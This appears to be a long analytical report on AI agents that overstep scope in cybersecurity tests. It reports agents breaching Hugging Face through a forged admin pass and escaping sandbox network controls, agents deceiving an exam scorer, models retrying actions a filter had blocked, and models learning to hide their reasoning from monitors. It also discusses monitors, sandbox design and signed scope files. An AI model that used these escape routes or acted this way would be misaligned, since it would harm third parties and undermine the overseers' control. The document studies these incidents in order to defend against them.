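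### Removing the skill

Filters and identity checks are of little use once a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can run the model privately and the developer can't recall it. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, therefore tried to make its open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real flaws, the released version solved 81% of tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the material.

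The strongest arguments for this method are that it needs no judgement about the user and that nobody can talk a model into using a skill it lacks. It also limits the harm a model can do when it misbehaves without a malicious user. But the reduction removed only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model, Kimi K3, which had solved 33.3%. Much of a model's hacking ability probably comes from general programming skill, which Moonshot had good reason to keep, and anyone with the weights can train the model on the missing material.

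Removing a skill from an open model takes it away from defenders as well as attackers. If Z.ai had removed enough to stop GLM-5.2 from understanding attacks, Hugging Face's responders would have lost the model they turned to. The loss most affects defenders who can't get a stronger hosted model, while a well-funded attacker can switch to another. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's rival open model scored 85.7% on the same test.

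### An attack with no attacker behind it

All three methods assume that the danger comes from the person using the model. In the July incident, the user was OpenAI, which would pass any identity check. OpenAI had turned off the content filters on purpose, and removing the skill from the model would have defeated the purpose of a test meant to measure it.

The agents also didn't behave like typical criminals. Forlini quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's technical report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things." Whenever it sent a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, it used a setting that only simulates the result. This restraint doesn't make the agents defenders, because Hugging Face had not agreed to the intrusion and the agents were trying to learn about their exam, not to make anyone safer.

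It helps to treat whether an act is an attack and who deserves blame for it as separate questions. Hugging Face had to fix the vulnerability and replace its credentials whether or not anyone wished it harm. Blame depends on what people at OpenAI knew and should have prevented. A safeguard against such attacks therefore has to check both the agent's user and whether the target's owner has given permission.

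### Claims to be doing research

Attackers sometimes pose as researchers. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators had told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security company and was doing defensive testing, and they had split the work into small tasks that looked innocent. An agent could make the same claim to another agent, which would have no better reason to believe it than Claude had.

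A provider could check some of these claims. For example, it could ask someone who wants to test a website to publish a short code on it, as companies that issue security certificates do. An outsider normally couldn't do this. But passing this check proves that someone controls the site, not that they own it, so an intruder who had already broken in could pass.

A requirement like this would also exclude researchers who look for flaws without asking the owner first, many of whom do useful work. In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the main computer-crime statute for good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, must try to avoid harming anyone, and must use the findings primarily to make such systems or their users safer. The department says that someone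 who looks for flaws in order to extort the owners does not qualify, even if they call it research. The policy does not bind state prosecutors or stop an owner from suing.

Prosecutors can apply this test by examining what the researcher did with the findings, but a model has to decide whether to help before there are any findings. Two people could send it identical requests to look for a flaw, both intending to report it, and one could change her mind after learning what the flaw was worth.

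## The argument that capable agents will not keep to these distinctions

Anyone who sets the scope of a task assumes that the agent can keep to it. Several writers gave reasons to doubt this long before agents could break into companies. Together with what happened in 2026, those reasons make an argument with five premises:

1. Institutional distinctions are not physical features of an agent's environment.
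2. An agent chooses actions by their effect on its objective.
3. A more capable agent finds more routes to its objective, including forbidden ones.
4. Training sometimes rewards an agent for taking a forbidden route.
5. Shame, career risk and punishment restrain people but do not restrain agents in the same way.

The argument has a strong conclusion, that capable agents cannot respect institutional distinctions, and a weaker one, that they will not do so reliably without special effort by their developers.

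### Lines that are not in the data

The classic text on the first premise is Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008), which responds to a proposal by Bill Hibbard. Hibbard had suggested training a simple machine to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then making human happiness, as that machine recognised it, the goal of more intelligent machines. *Magical Categories* objects that a machine with this goal might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. The simple machine's training pictures would have included smiles, frowns, cats and boats, but no microscopic smiley faces, so a rule that counts them as smiles fits the pictures as well as one that doesn't. Which rule is right depends on what the people who labelled the pictures wanted, and the pictures don't contain that information.

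Images made of four black or white squares illustrate the problem. There are 16 such images, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. Once someone has labelled 10 of the images, 64 of those ways still fit the labels, and which one the learner adopts depends on its own tendencies.

Yudkowsky also retells a story, possibly untrue, about a neural network that researchers trained to spot camouflaged tanks for the US Army. They had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network learned to recognise the weather. An agent could learn a false sign of permission in the same way. If every system it could reach in training was a legitimate target, "attack what you have permission to attack" and "attack what you can reach" would fit its training equally well. The two rules would lead to different actions only when the agent could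 reach a system it had no permission to attack, for example because somebody had misconfigured a firewall. Opus 4.7 made roughly this mistake. Anthropic found that the model treated a real company as in scope partly because it could reach the company's site from the exercise network.

Hibbard replied that a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous would easily make distinctions that are trivial for people. The evidence since then mostly supports him on whether agents can recognise such distinctions. Language models learn from a great deal of text about contracts, permission and trespass, and many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that doing so was out of scope. Recognition also seems to be improving. Anthropic placed different models at the decisive moments of two of its incidents and asked whether the systems were real. Mythos 5.1 answered yes about 65% of the time in one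 incident and 79% in the other, while Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 did so at most 22% of the time. However, Mythos 5.1 was judging another model's actions, which may be easier than judging its own.

Yudkowsky also argued to Hibbard that a machine could fail even if it learned exactly which expressions people count as smiles. While it was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so it would seem to work. Once it was powerful enough, it would force people's faces into permanent smiles. Knowing where a line is does not help if the objective gives the machine no reason to stay on the right side of it. The lack of a physical mark explains why nothing in the environment stops an agent from crossing a line, but not why an agent that recognises the line would cross it.

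### Prohibitions and their neighbours

If an agent compares actions only by their results, a rule matters to it only when breaking the rule changes the result. Adding prohibitions one at a time may not help much. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains that a banned action probably scored well, so the agent will often choose the most similar action still allowed, which may be just as dangerous. Designers can forbid the centre square in noughts and crosses without worrying that another square is also the centre, but if they forbid an agent to make people happy with heroin, they also have to think of every other drug with a similar effect.

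Anthropic has seen behaviour like this. In one simulated test, a model reasoned that "publishing a package to a registry isn't really 'attacking' the registry." Anthropic also replayed parts of its incidents with a filter that blocked dangerous actions and told the model why. Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different version of the same action, and the filter blocked it again. Opus 4.7 usually gave up its attack on the real company. These limited experiments suggest that some models, but not all, tend to look for the nearest unblocked action.

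A more basic objection is that an agent's objective can include the distinction. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of unsolved problems in the theory of agents, describes two ways to use a device that scores outcomes. An agent told to get high scores from the device has a motive to tamper with it. In Daniel Dewey's alternative, the agent uses the device as it is now to score each plan's expected outcome, so a plan to tamper with the device gets a low score.

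In an exam, likewise, an agent that wants the scorer to report a pass has a reason to deceive the scorer, while one that wants to solve the task within the rules does not, because deception would not solve the task. Both agents choose actions by their effect on an objective, so the second premise alone does not imply that an agent will fail to keep to these distinctions.

Giving an agent the better objective is difficult because developers cannot simply write down "within the rules", and training works through scores. Demski and Garrabrant point out that even an agent that correctly looks to people for its standard might change what people want so that they are easier to satisfy. "Anything marked as the true repository of value gets hacked," they write. In ExploitGym, the scorer was marked this way, and METR found that the agents taking the test spent days trying to deceive it.

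### What capability changes

Demski and Garrabrant imagine two agents. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller, so he can't win by rewiring the console. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change, and nothing limits her to a fixed set of inputs and outputs. The agents in July were in Emmy's position, because the software server, the scorer's records and the other agents all belonged to the same world as the target. People who write exams for agents tend to picture Alexei, with the target as the game and the flag as the score. A weak agent in Emmy's position may look like Alexei because it can't find routes to the flag that bypass the target.

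A simple model shows when the extra routes matter. Let *b* be the value to the agent of passing, *p* its chance of passing by a permitted route, *q* its chance by a forbidden one, and *w* the weight it gives to the line, measured in the same units as *b*. The agent crosses when

(q − p) × b > w

Suppose that *b* is 10 and *w* is 2.

| Agent and task | *p* | *q* | (q − p) × b | Does it cross? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
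| Weak agent, hard task | 5% | 10% | 0.5 | No |
| Capable agent, same task | 90% | 95% | 0.5 | No |
| Capable agent, harder task | 5% | 95% | 9 | Yes |

As an agent becomes more capable, it is no longer tempted to cross the line on tasks it can now pass honestly, but it is more tempted on tasks that are still too hard. Developers keep setting harder tasks, so more capable agents are not necessarily tempted less often. But if *w* were 10 or more, the agent would never cross, however many routes it found, because no route could be worth more than the pass. More capability therefore leads to more crossing only if the agent gives the line too little weight.

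That condition also applies to Ajeya Cotra's warning about sandboxes. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra, one of METR's investigators, calls it a "losing battle" to focus only on securing test environments. She argues that developers can strengthen a sandbox, but in six months their agents will be much more capable, and agents with the same motivations will try their hardest to find the remaining holes.

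Training agents to give the line enough weight may not be enough, because a trained weight is only an approximation, and intense searching tends to find the places where an approximation fails. Demski and Garrabrant discuss this under Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once someone optimises for it. In the extremal variety, the measure works well for ordinary actions but fails for extreme ones, so a weak agent never reveals the fault.

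One proposed partial remedy is quantilization. The agent starts with a set of actions whose scores are wrong by no more than *c* on average, keeps the best-scoring fraction *f*, and chooses one of those at random. The expected overestimate is then at most *c*/*f*. If *c* is 0.01, this limit is 0.02 when the agent chooses from the best half, 1 when it chooses from the best 1%, and 100 when it chooses from the best one in 10,000. The error may never get that large, but the guarantee weakens as the agent selects more strictly.

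Recent models provide the best evidence against a simple link between capability and crossing boundaries. Anthropic gave its models ordinary programming tasks that they could not finish without probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox. Sonnet 4.6 tried to get out in 70% of runs, Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1, the most capable model in the comparison, in none. The decline was not steady, since Mythos 5 tried in 59% of runs and the older Opus 4.8 in 35%. The newer models may also have behaved well because they suspected a test. The results still count against the idea that capability makes this behaviour inevitable, but they are weaker evidence of what happens by default, because Anthropic had worked to remove it.

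### Incomplete contracts

Training can reward an agent for crossing a distinction that nobody wants it to cross, because the reward may fail to capture what people want. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) conclude that such failures are routine and largely unavoidable. They compare the reward that trains an AI system with a contract between an employer and a worker. A complete contract would specify what happens after every action in every circumstance. Economists and lawyers have long accepted that people can rarely write one, because they can't foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and courts can't verify some of the facts. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what both sides take for granted, such as that the buyer need not pay for rotten peas.

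They also draw on work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that when some parts of a job are easier to measure than others, strong incentives for the measurable parts draw effort away from the rest. A school that pays teachers by test scores gets more test preparation and less creative problem-solving, so it may do better to pay a fixed salary. In a hacking exercise, flags are easy to count and staying in scope is hard to check. By this reasoning, a developer that can't check how an agent got its flag should consider weakening the reward for it.

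Some signs of this problem appeared in Mythos 5's training. Anthropic looked for episodes in which the model acknowledged a constraint and then argued its way around it. In 42% of the episodes it flagged, the model argued that the tests wouldn't check for compliance. In another 13%, it had found a loophole.

The same data also count against this argument, since such episodes fell from 3.4% of the total to 2.0% during training. In a separate test of biased reasoning, Opus 5's median score fell from 5 early in training to 1, the best possible score, by the end. Training can teach restraint as well as cheating, and developers have some choice about which they get. But they can penalise only the crossings they detect. An agent that hides a crossing well enough still gets the reward, so the most skilful cheating is the hardest to train away.

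### What restrains people

Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box she carries across a room and doesn't cover vases. If somebody puts a vase in her way, she walks around it. A robot rewarded for each box and not penalized for breakages knocks it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute the difference to terms that a community adds to every contract. The worker knows she might have to pay for the vase, lose her job or reputation, or feel ashamed.

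Outside penalties such as dismissal seem difficult to apply to AI systems. Törnberg (2026) argues in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that human institutions often rely on lasting identities, reputations and the expectation of future favours, but people can copy, replace or reconfigure an agent. It is unclear what dismissal would mean for a model with thousands of copies running. Törnberg therefore wants to hold the people and organisations that operate agents accountable, and regards how institutional rules affect the agents themselves as an open empirical question.

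Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that agents could acquire an equivalent of shame by learning norms. An agent would learn to predict which actions a community would judge wrongful, and would count that judgement as a loss. They propose this instead of a fixed list of values because whether an agent may break a vase while moving boxes depends on the circumstances. The boxes might contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need, or the vase might be sacred to them. Children show that this kind of learning is possible. Very young children object when someone breaks the arbitrary rules of a game they have just learned, and between the ages of two and three they come to understand that a rule can apply in one context and not another.

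However, an agent that predicts a judgement it dislikes can avoid that judgement by hiding what it did. The agents taking ExploitGym, for example, predicted that a scorer would reject their flags, so they tried to deceive it. The loss therefore has to depend on what people would think if they knew everything. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's wording, that an action "would be judged by external human communities to be wrongful", allows this reading, but they don't say how to build such an agent.

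People break these rules too. Mechanics paid per repair sometimes recommend repairs that a car does not need, and companies often respond to a new law by doing something its wording does not quite cover. An agent should therefore be compared with the people who would otherwise do the work, not with a perfect employee. If human contractors left their agreed scope in 1% of jobs and an agent did so in 0.5%, replacing them would reduce the number of breaches. AISI, Gray Swan and Anthropic compared models with other models, so their results cannot show whether today's agents break these rules more or less often than people do.

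Even if AI agents broke rules at the same rate as employees, the risks would differ. If 1,000 employees each had an independent 1% chance of breaking a rule, about 10 would break it, and it would be extremely unlikely for 100 to do so. A thousand copies of one model may all respond alike to the same situation, so that on most days none breaks the rule and occasionally hundreds do. In July, hundreds of agents joined the same attack. Institutions designed for scattered individual misconduct would need to prepare for many agents breaking a rule at once.

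### Three explanations of the incidents

In HSToday's *Why Agentic AI Requires a New Approach to Security Testing*, intelligence and security analyst Anna Corsaro blames the tests. She argues that institutions make a "category mistake" by testing agents with procedures designed for search engines and databases. Those tools return an answer without acting on their surroundings, whereas an agent treats whatever it finds as a possible means to its goal. If the tester leaves the limits vague, the agent extends its activity to whatever they don't clearly exclude. Three organisations with different technical setups had similar problems within months of one another, which suggests a shared error in how people design tests. None of the instructions in Anthropic's four incidents stated which systems were in scope.

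Corsaro sensibly proposes that testers separate the exercise from live systems, state its limits, specify the task precisely, supply only the tools it needs, and watch the agent throughout. But her claim that an agent's behaviour depends more on the context than on the model is hard to reconcile with AISI's tests, in which one model took nearly all the unsanctioned actions. She also concedes that AISI did not think the conditions fully explained what happened.

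In a later assessment, Anthropic attributes its incidents largely to dispositions formed in training: biased reasoning and recklessness. This explains why models behave differently in the same test, and why Mythos 5 could admit that its target might be real and still carry on. The best support comes from training experiments. An Opus model trained on tasks that it could cheat at went on to attack simulated outsiders, and a version of Mythos 5 trained on more exercises in restraint showed less biased reasoning. The sandbox results also show that the problem extends to ordinary programming. The explanation is incomplete, though, because Anthropic found no single cause of Mythos 5's behaviour. It is also circular to call a model reckless because it acted recklessly, unless the disposition also predicts what the model will do elsewhere, and Anthropic's tests before release did not predict these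 incidents.

The security expert Bruce Schneier blames what he calls genie behavior, which his website post *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) defines as doing what people ask in ways they do not expect or want. For example, when Dionysus granted King Midas's wish that everything he touched should turn to gold, Midas's food and daughter turned to gold too. In *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026), Schneier distinguishes genie behavior from prompt injection because the user and the AI are both trying to get the task done and nobody is tricking anyone.

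The strength of this explanation is that it applies to many kinds of cases. In *AIs as Modern Genies*, Raghavan and Schneier (2026) compare the Hugging Face attack with two everyday cases. One agent ran into a problem during a routine task and deleted a company's database and all its backups. Another got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. The gym booking involved no hacking exam, and the agent did exactly what its user had asked.

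Schneier read the instructions AISI had given its agents and concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models "didn't break any rules—they found loopholes in the rules." One of his readers noted that the instructions also told the agents to try different methods and tools rather than give up if their first approach failed. Schneier's account fits AISI's incident better than OpenAI's. ExploitGym's instructions explicitly ruled out other approaches, and agents that wrote they lacked permission to attack Hugging Face had not found a loophole.

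The three explanations are compatible. A vague test can create an opportunity, an agent can use it by pursuing its goal literally, and training can explain why one model does so and another does not. But the explanations call for different remedies, so it matters how much each contributes.

### An experiment that could separate them

The most informative test would give agents a task they cannot complete by permitted means, state the scope clearly, and leave no doubt that the systems outside it are real. The explanations predict different results:

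| Main cause | What agents would do |
|---|---|
| Badly specified tests | Nearly all would stop and report that they could not finish |
| Literal pursuit of goals | They would avoid what the wording forbids and look for a harmful route it does not mention |
| Dispositions formed in training | Some models would cross anyway, and which ones did so would depend on their training |

Anthropic now advises testers to state the scope of a test as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of a claim, such as "You do not have internet access". If someone leaves a connection open by mistake, the claim is false and may lead the agent to doubt that anything it sees is real, but the instruction still applies.

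Existing experiments come close to this test, and they point to different causes in different models. An operator's note forbidding access stopped Opus 4.7 completely, as Corsaro would predict. But Mythos 5 still attacked in a few of AISI's replays despite an explicit ban. In Anthropic's replays, a reminder of the scope lost much of its effect on Mythos 5 within three turns. The instruction was just as clear by then, so vagueness can't explain the change.

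After Anthropic told Mythos 5 outright that a host was on the public internet, the model sometimes searched for a simulated way to upload its package instead. It may have been looking for a loophole, or it may have been trying to finish the exercise without hurting anyone. To tell which, researchers would need to see what it did when it found another real system.

Running the full experiment on an unsuspecting company would be unethical, but researchers could put their own server on the public internet and truthfully tell the agent that it is live and off limits. They could repeat this with versions of one model that differ only in their training to see how much the training affects the result. To test whether the agent pursues its goal literally, they could add harmful routes to the goal that the instructions don't mention.

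### What each conclusion needs

The five premises as written are much too weak to support the strong conclusion that capable agents cannot respect institutional distinctions. One way to reach it is to strengthen the first premise to say that agents can never learn to recognise lines that have no physical mark, but the evidence is against that. Another is to strengthen the second, third and fifth premises to say that no training could give an agent an objective that puts enough weight on the line, that a capable enough agent will always find a route valuable enough to outweigh it, and that nothing could replace shame or punishment. The fourth premise, about what training sometimes rewards, is irrelevant here because the conclusion is about every possible kind of training.

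There are already counterexamples among today's agents. One agent on OpenAI's message board gave up a promising plan because another agent vetoed it, and Opus 5.5 held back from attacking outsiders mainly because it judged that attacking them would be harmful or out of scope. A defender of the strong conclusion could answer that "capable" means far more capable than any present model. No current experiment could refute that version, and none directly supports it. Demski and Garrabrant describe the obstacles as open problems and do not claim to have proved them insoluble.

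The weak conclusion needs only modest versions of the premises: nothing in the environment marks the distinction, the agent cares a good deal about finishing its task, some forbidden routes work better than the permitted ones, ordinary training does not reliably correct for this, and no outside penalty makes up for what training misses. All of these were true of the agents in July, and most were true of Mythos 5.

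How long the weak conclusion stays true depends on what counts as the default. If training routinely includes exercises in restraint, and newer models still do well when they don't suspect a test, agents may come to stay within scope by default on ordinary work. Long runs on impossible tasks are a harder case, because the agent can succeed only by going out of scope and has thousands of actions in which to find a way.

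## Technical measures that make the distinctions hold

An agent that has an impossible task and can take thousands of actions will probably test whatever confines it. The builders of the enclosure should therefore assume that the agent will not respect the boundary at all. Other measures, such as written limits and training, depend partly on the agent's cooperation, and they are most useful where an enclosure is impractical or has failed.

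### Barriers that need no cooperation

Four ordinary security measures turn a rule into a fact about the machine, so that an agent that ignores the rule still gets nowhere.

| Measure | The rule behind it | What happens if the agent ignores the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | Stay inside the exercise | The connection fails because no route leads out |
| Least privilege | Use only what the task needs | The service refuses the request |
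| A separate credential for each agent | Act only in your own name | Other agents' files don't open, and the log shows who tried |
| No shared service that agents can write to | Don't confer with other candidates | The agent has nowhere to leave a note that another could read |

The agents at OpenAI shared a credential and could all write to the same software store, Artifactory. The credential was meant only for fetching software, but a single flaw let an agent use it to gain much more access. According to OpenAI, the agent used the credential in late June to get a genuine refresh token, which a program exchanges for a new access pass. The agent submitted this token with a forged administrator pass. Artifactory should have rejected the forged pass because its signature was invalid, but it issued a new pass with a valid signature and administrator rights.

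OpenAI then removed the shared credential from new runs and blocked the faulty route, but Artifactory had other flaws that nobody knew about. On 9 July an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection. The agent then connected through Artifactory, which the controls allowed to reach the internet.

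This is why security engineers want several independent layers. Suppose each layer has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that a determined agent will find. Two independent layers would then both fail 1% of the time, and three would all fail 0.1% of the time. If there is also a 5% chance of a flaw that defeats every layer at once, such as a hole in a service that all of them let through, the chance of escape with two layers rises to about 6%, and a third layer lowers it only to about 5%. Removing the shared service would help more than adding the third layer.

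OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from its research sandboxes. It now isolates high-risk runs from the network at both the sandbox and the surrounding cluster of machines, and it is adding controls to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits. Anthropic concedes that it had relied largely on one layer, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to allow only a connection to the model, and to keep the keys for that connection outside the sandbox so that an agent that takes over the sandbox can't steal them. Before a test begins, the model should try to break out under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox, with orders to stop and report if it succeeds.

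Isolation suits tests better than ordinary work. An AI travel agent can't book a flight without internet access, and even some of OpenAI's research runs need web pages, which they now get through a controlled cache. Once an agent has legitimate outside access, somebody has to tell it what that access is for.

### Stating the line

Anthropic now wants every test prompt to list the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. Experiments on its own incidents suggest this would help some models a great deal and others less. An operator's note stopped Opus 4.7 completely, but Mythos 5 began to ignore a reminder within a few turns. A limit should therefore appear both at the top of the agent's instructions and again when the agent is about to act.

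Software can supply such reminders if the permission is in a form that programs can read. For a hacking exercise, it might be a short file:

```
target:   10.0.4.17
actions:  scan, exploit
expires:  18:00 today
default:  out of scope
```

The last line matters most, because it covers every system the author didn't think of. The agent, the firewall and a monitor can all read the same file, which would prevent a mismatch like the one in Anthropic's incidents, where the prompt described a closed network but the machines were online. But a shared file makes the layers less independent. If someone types the wrong address in it, all three will accept the wrong target.

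Anyone can write such a file, so an agent also needs a reason to believe it. A digital signature provides part of that reason. The issuer signs the file with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that it came from that issuer and hasn't been altered. Ordinary software should do the checking instead of the model, because a model may not reliably separate data from instructions and could be fooled by a web page containing the words "signature valid". The software also needs a list of who may grant permission for which systems, because a valid signature doesn't show that the signer has authority over a server. Finally, the file should name the target and an expiry time, or an agent could reuse the permission on another server or after it should have ended.

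A signature can't guarantee that a statement is true. Suppose a developer signs a statement saying "this system is real" for every real system its agents encounter, and an agent initially believes that 1 system in 1,000 is real. If testers attach the same signed statement to only 1 simulated system in 10,000, an agent that sees it should be about 91% confident that the system is real. If testers attach it to 1 simulated system in 10 to make alignment tests more convincing, the agent should be only about 1% confident. Each deceptive test makes true statements less believable later, and stronger cryptography can't fix this.

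Labels about scope avoid much of this problem. A label saying that a server is real is false if the server is simulated. But when the person who sets the task labels a server out of scope, the label itself puts the server out of scope, just as an umpire's call makes a batter out, whether the server is real or simulated. A developer could therefore promise never to sign a false scope label and still run realistic tests, because the label wouldn't reveal whether the agent was in one. The promise has to allow for ownership, though, because the person who sets a task can put any system out of scope but has no authority to put a stranger's server in scope.

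Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used unsigned text in their replays, so their results don't show how much a signature would add. Signatures would probably help most with agents that discount text they can't verify. Mythos 5 sometimes attacked even under a heading that prohibited attacks, and signing that heading would not have made the model give it more weight.

### Stopping an action in progress

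If an agent proposes a forbidden action, a reviewer can still catch it before the computer carries it out. The harness, the software that runs the model's commands, first sends each risky command to the reviewer, which is a classifier or another model. The reviewer allows the command, blocks it or asks a person.

Companies normally run such reviewers in their products, along with system prompts that tell the model to stay within bounds. After the July incident, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how often a model attacks systems outside the scope of ExploitGym, the hacking exam its agents had been taking. In preliminary experiments, the rate was in some cases more than 100 times lower when the model ran with the harness and system prompt from OpenAI's products instead of the plainer ones used in research.

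That is a large drop for measures that leave the model unchanged. But OpenAI gives no absolute rates, and it changed the harness and the prompt together, so it is unclear which of them caused the drop. Even a hundredth of a high rate can be too much. If half of all agents attacked before the change and one in 200 did afterwards, a group of 1,200, the number on the July message board, would still include about six attackers.

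The result suggests that keeping an instruction to stay within bounds would be an easy way to improve the tests. Unlike a classifier, the instruction would still let the agent attack its assigned target, so the tests would probably lose little accuracy.

OpenAI's products use an automatic reviewer, a second model that checks commands needing special permission. OpenAI also ran this reviewer on records from the incident, and it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run that OpenAI tested. A separate monitor that reads agents' chains of thought would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI has since extended this monitor to training and evaluations. People still have to act on alerts, and in June they let the exam continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that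 an alert is false.

Anthropic made similar checks on three of its own four incidents. The classifiers that screen use of its products for malicious hacking would have blocked all three. But they were triggered within the first 7,000 tokens by instructions that described a hacking exercise, so this doesn't show that they could recognise an attack on the wrong target. When Anthropic scored only the models' actions, each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in every incident, including many from before the model had reached the internet. A safeguard that blocks hacking in general would have ended these exercises even if the agent had stayed in scope.

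Anthropic's auto mode comes closer to enforcing a scope. It checks each of a coding agent's actions for dangerous steps the user may not have wanted. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic suspects that the research model's attack looked too much like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, which auto mode was instructed to allow.

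These percentages matter more over a long attack than for a single step. Suppose an attack needs five steps and the reviewer judges each one independently. At a 66% block rate, the agent gets all five through on the first try about 0.5% of the time. At a 7% block rate, it does so about 70% of the time. Retries help the agent, and Mythos 5 tried variations on blocked actions. Auto mode limits retries by asking the user what to do after three blocks in a row. This works only if a user is there and reads the question.

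In August, Anthropic described a stricter reviewer for its evaluations. If a model aggressively probes its sandbox or unexpectedly gets internet access, the reviewer blocks the action, alerts a person and ends the task, so the model can't try a variation. Anthropic later found that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents, but it had built them after studying those incidents, so they may do worse on new kinds of attack. A reviewer can also adopt the agent's mistake, as Anthropic's offline monitor did when it accepted that Mythos 5's targets were simulated.

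### Training a model to accept the line

Developers can also try to make agents less likely to attempt a crossing, partly by no longer rewarding it in training. During its month-long freeze on changes to training tasks in spring 2026, Anthropic rebuilt its review process and required every repaired task to pass again before reuse. It had also discovered that some training runs had accidentally scored the model's chain of thought. This is dangerous because a model that loses reward for writing down a bad plan may learn to leave the plan out, and monitors that read the reasoning would then miss it. Anthropic faced the same problem when it added its new reviewer to training, so it modified the reviewer to avoid rewarding models for evading it.

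The other part is to reward restraint, with exercises like those that Anthropic left out of Mythos 5's training. The best evidence that they work is the company's later comparison of the released model with a version trained on more of them. Both started from the same checkpoint midway through training, which averaged 5.2 for biased reasoning (lower is better). The released version ended at 4.1 and the other at 2.8, so the added exercises roughly doubled the improvement.

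The comparison is limited because the scores come from 12 simulated scenarios graded by another model. The released version's training also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. This may explain some of the difference, since an agent that has learned not to ask questions is less likely to ask whether a system is in scope. Even so, the result agrees with Anthropic's reverse experiment, in which a model trained on 80 flawed tasks later attacked simulated outsiders.

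OpenAI plans similar changes. It intends to extend rewards that discourage misaligned behaviour to more of its training, teach agents to be wary of messages from unverified sources, and set levels of misconduct at which staff must intervene in a training run. It has not published results for these changes.

### Rules that run outside the model

A software institution is a program outside the model that keeps the official record and controls what enters it. This goes further than having a reviewer look for bad actions. An agent can propose anything, but its proposal counts as a sale or a finished job only when the program accepts it. The idea goes back to the electronic institutions of the early 2000s, which Marsden and colleagues describe as enforcing their rules regardless of what happened inside the agents.

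Marsden and colleagues test this claim in a simulated settlement, changing the agents while keeping the rules fixed. The five inhabitants have duties such as drawing water and hauling ore, and a ledger accepts or rejects each action they attempt.

| Change to the agents | Effect on their behaviour |
|---|---|
| Removing the filter on what they remember | Stored beliefs rose from about 800 to 44,000, and accepted acts fell from about 17 a week to 6 |
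| Killing them during a task and starting fresh ones | Work resumed 20 simulated minutes later |
| Replacing them with a language model | It tried to use a resource reserved by someone else 1 to 3 times per run, compared with about 40 for the original agents |
| Giving them a false report | Agents that trusted the source made about 900 futile attempts per run; agents that distrusted it made none |

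Throughout, the ledger kept a single history, gave a reason for each refusal, preserved the duties of agents that had stopped running for their successors, never accepted the same work twice, and never accepted a false claim that a job was finished.

One objection is that the rules held because the researchers wrote them into the program. Marsden and colleagues reply that engineers also design databases to stay consistent, and that it is still worth testing whether they do under strain. This is a fair answer for the four properties that the agents' errors or deaths put under strain, but not for false claims of completion, because no agent made one. The ledger is also ordinary software, like Artifactory, which was supposed to refuse forged passes too, but agents looked for a case in which it didn't and found one.

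Marsden and colleagues also kept the agents fixed and changed the institution. A simulated tribunal had to decide why parts of a mine had collapsed after sabotage. At first, it blamed an innocent person in 44 of 107 cases. After the researchers added one rule that let it distinguish a sudden alarm from a long-standing one, the number fell to 4. The tribunal had followed its procedure before the change too, so a program can apply its rules perfectly and still produce bad results if the rules are bad.

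### A governed market

In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci and colleagues propose governing agents with a public graph that defines who may act, what others can observe and which actions carry a penalty. In a companion paper, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in a simulated market. Two firms, each run by a language model told to maximise its profit, repeatedly decided how much of two products to make. The firms could collude without communicating if each made only one product and left the other to its rival, giving each a near-monopoly.

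The experiment compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each, using three small commercial models on their own and in mixed pairs. In the first condition, firms had no rules. In the second, they had a written prohibition on collusion and dividing the market. In the third, a program measured how far each firm specialised and how concentrated each market was. When the figures crossed a threshold, the program issued a warning, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and finally a suspension.

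| Rules | Runs with severe collusion | Average collusion score (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 3.10 |
| Written prohibition | 44.4% | 3.02 |
| Monitoring and penalties | 5.6% | 1.82 |

The written prohibition made no reliable difference, and two firms that both ran GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. The penalties follow a simple rule of deterrence. If *g* is the extra profit from colluding, *p* the chance that the program detects it and *S* the cost of the penalty, collusion doesn't pay when

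p × S ≥ g

With an extra profit of $300 and an even chance of detection, the penalty has to cost at least $600.

A firm could still choose any quantities it liked except during a suspension, so this was mostly enforcement and not regimentation. The enforcer, however, was regimented, since it was an ordinary program that could apply only the penalties on its public list. This design is one practical way to avoid an endless chain of enforcers, each overseeing the one before it.

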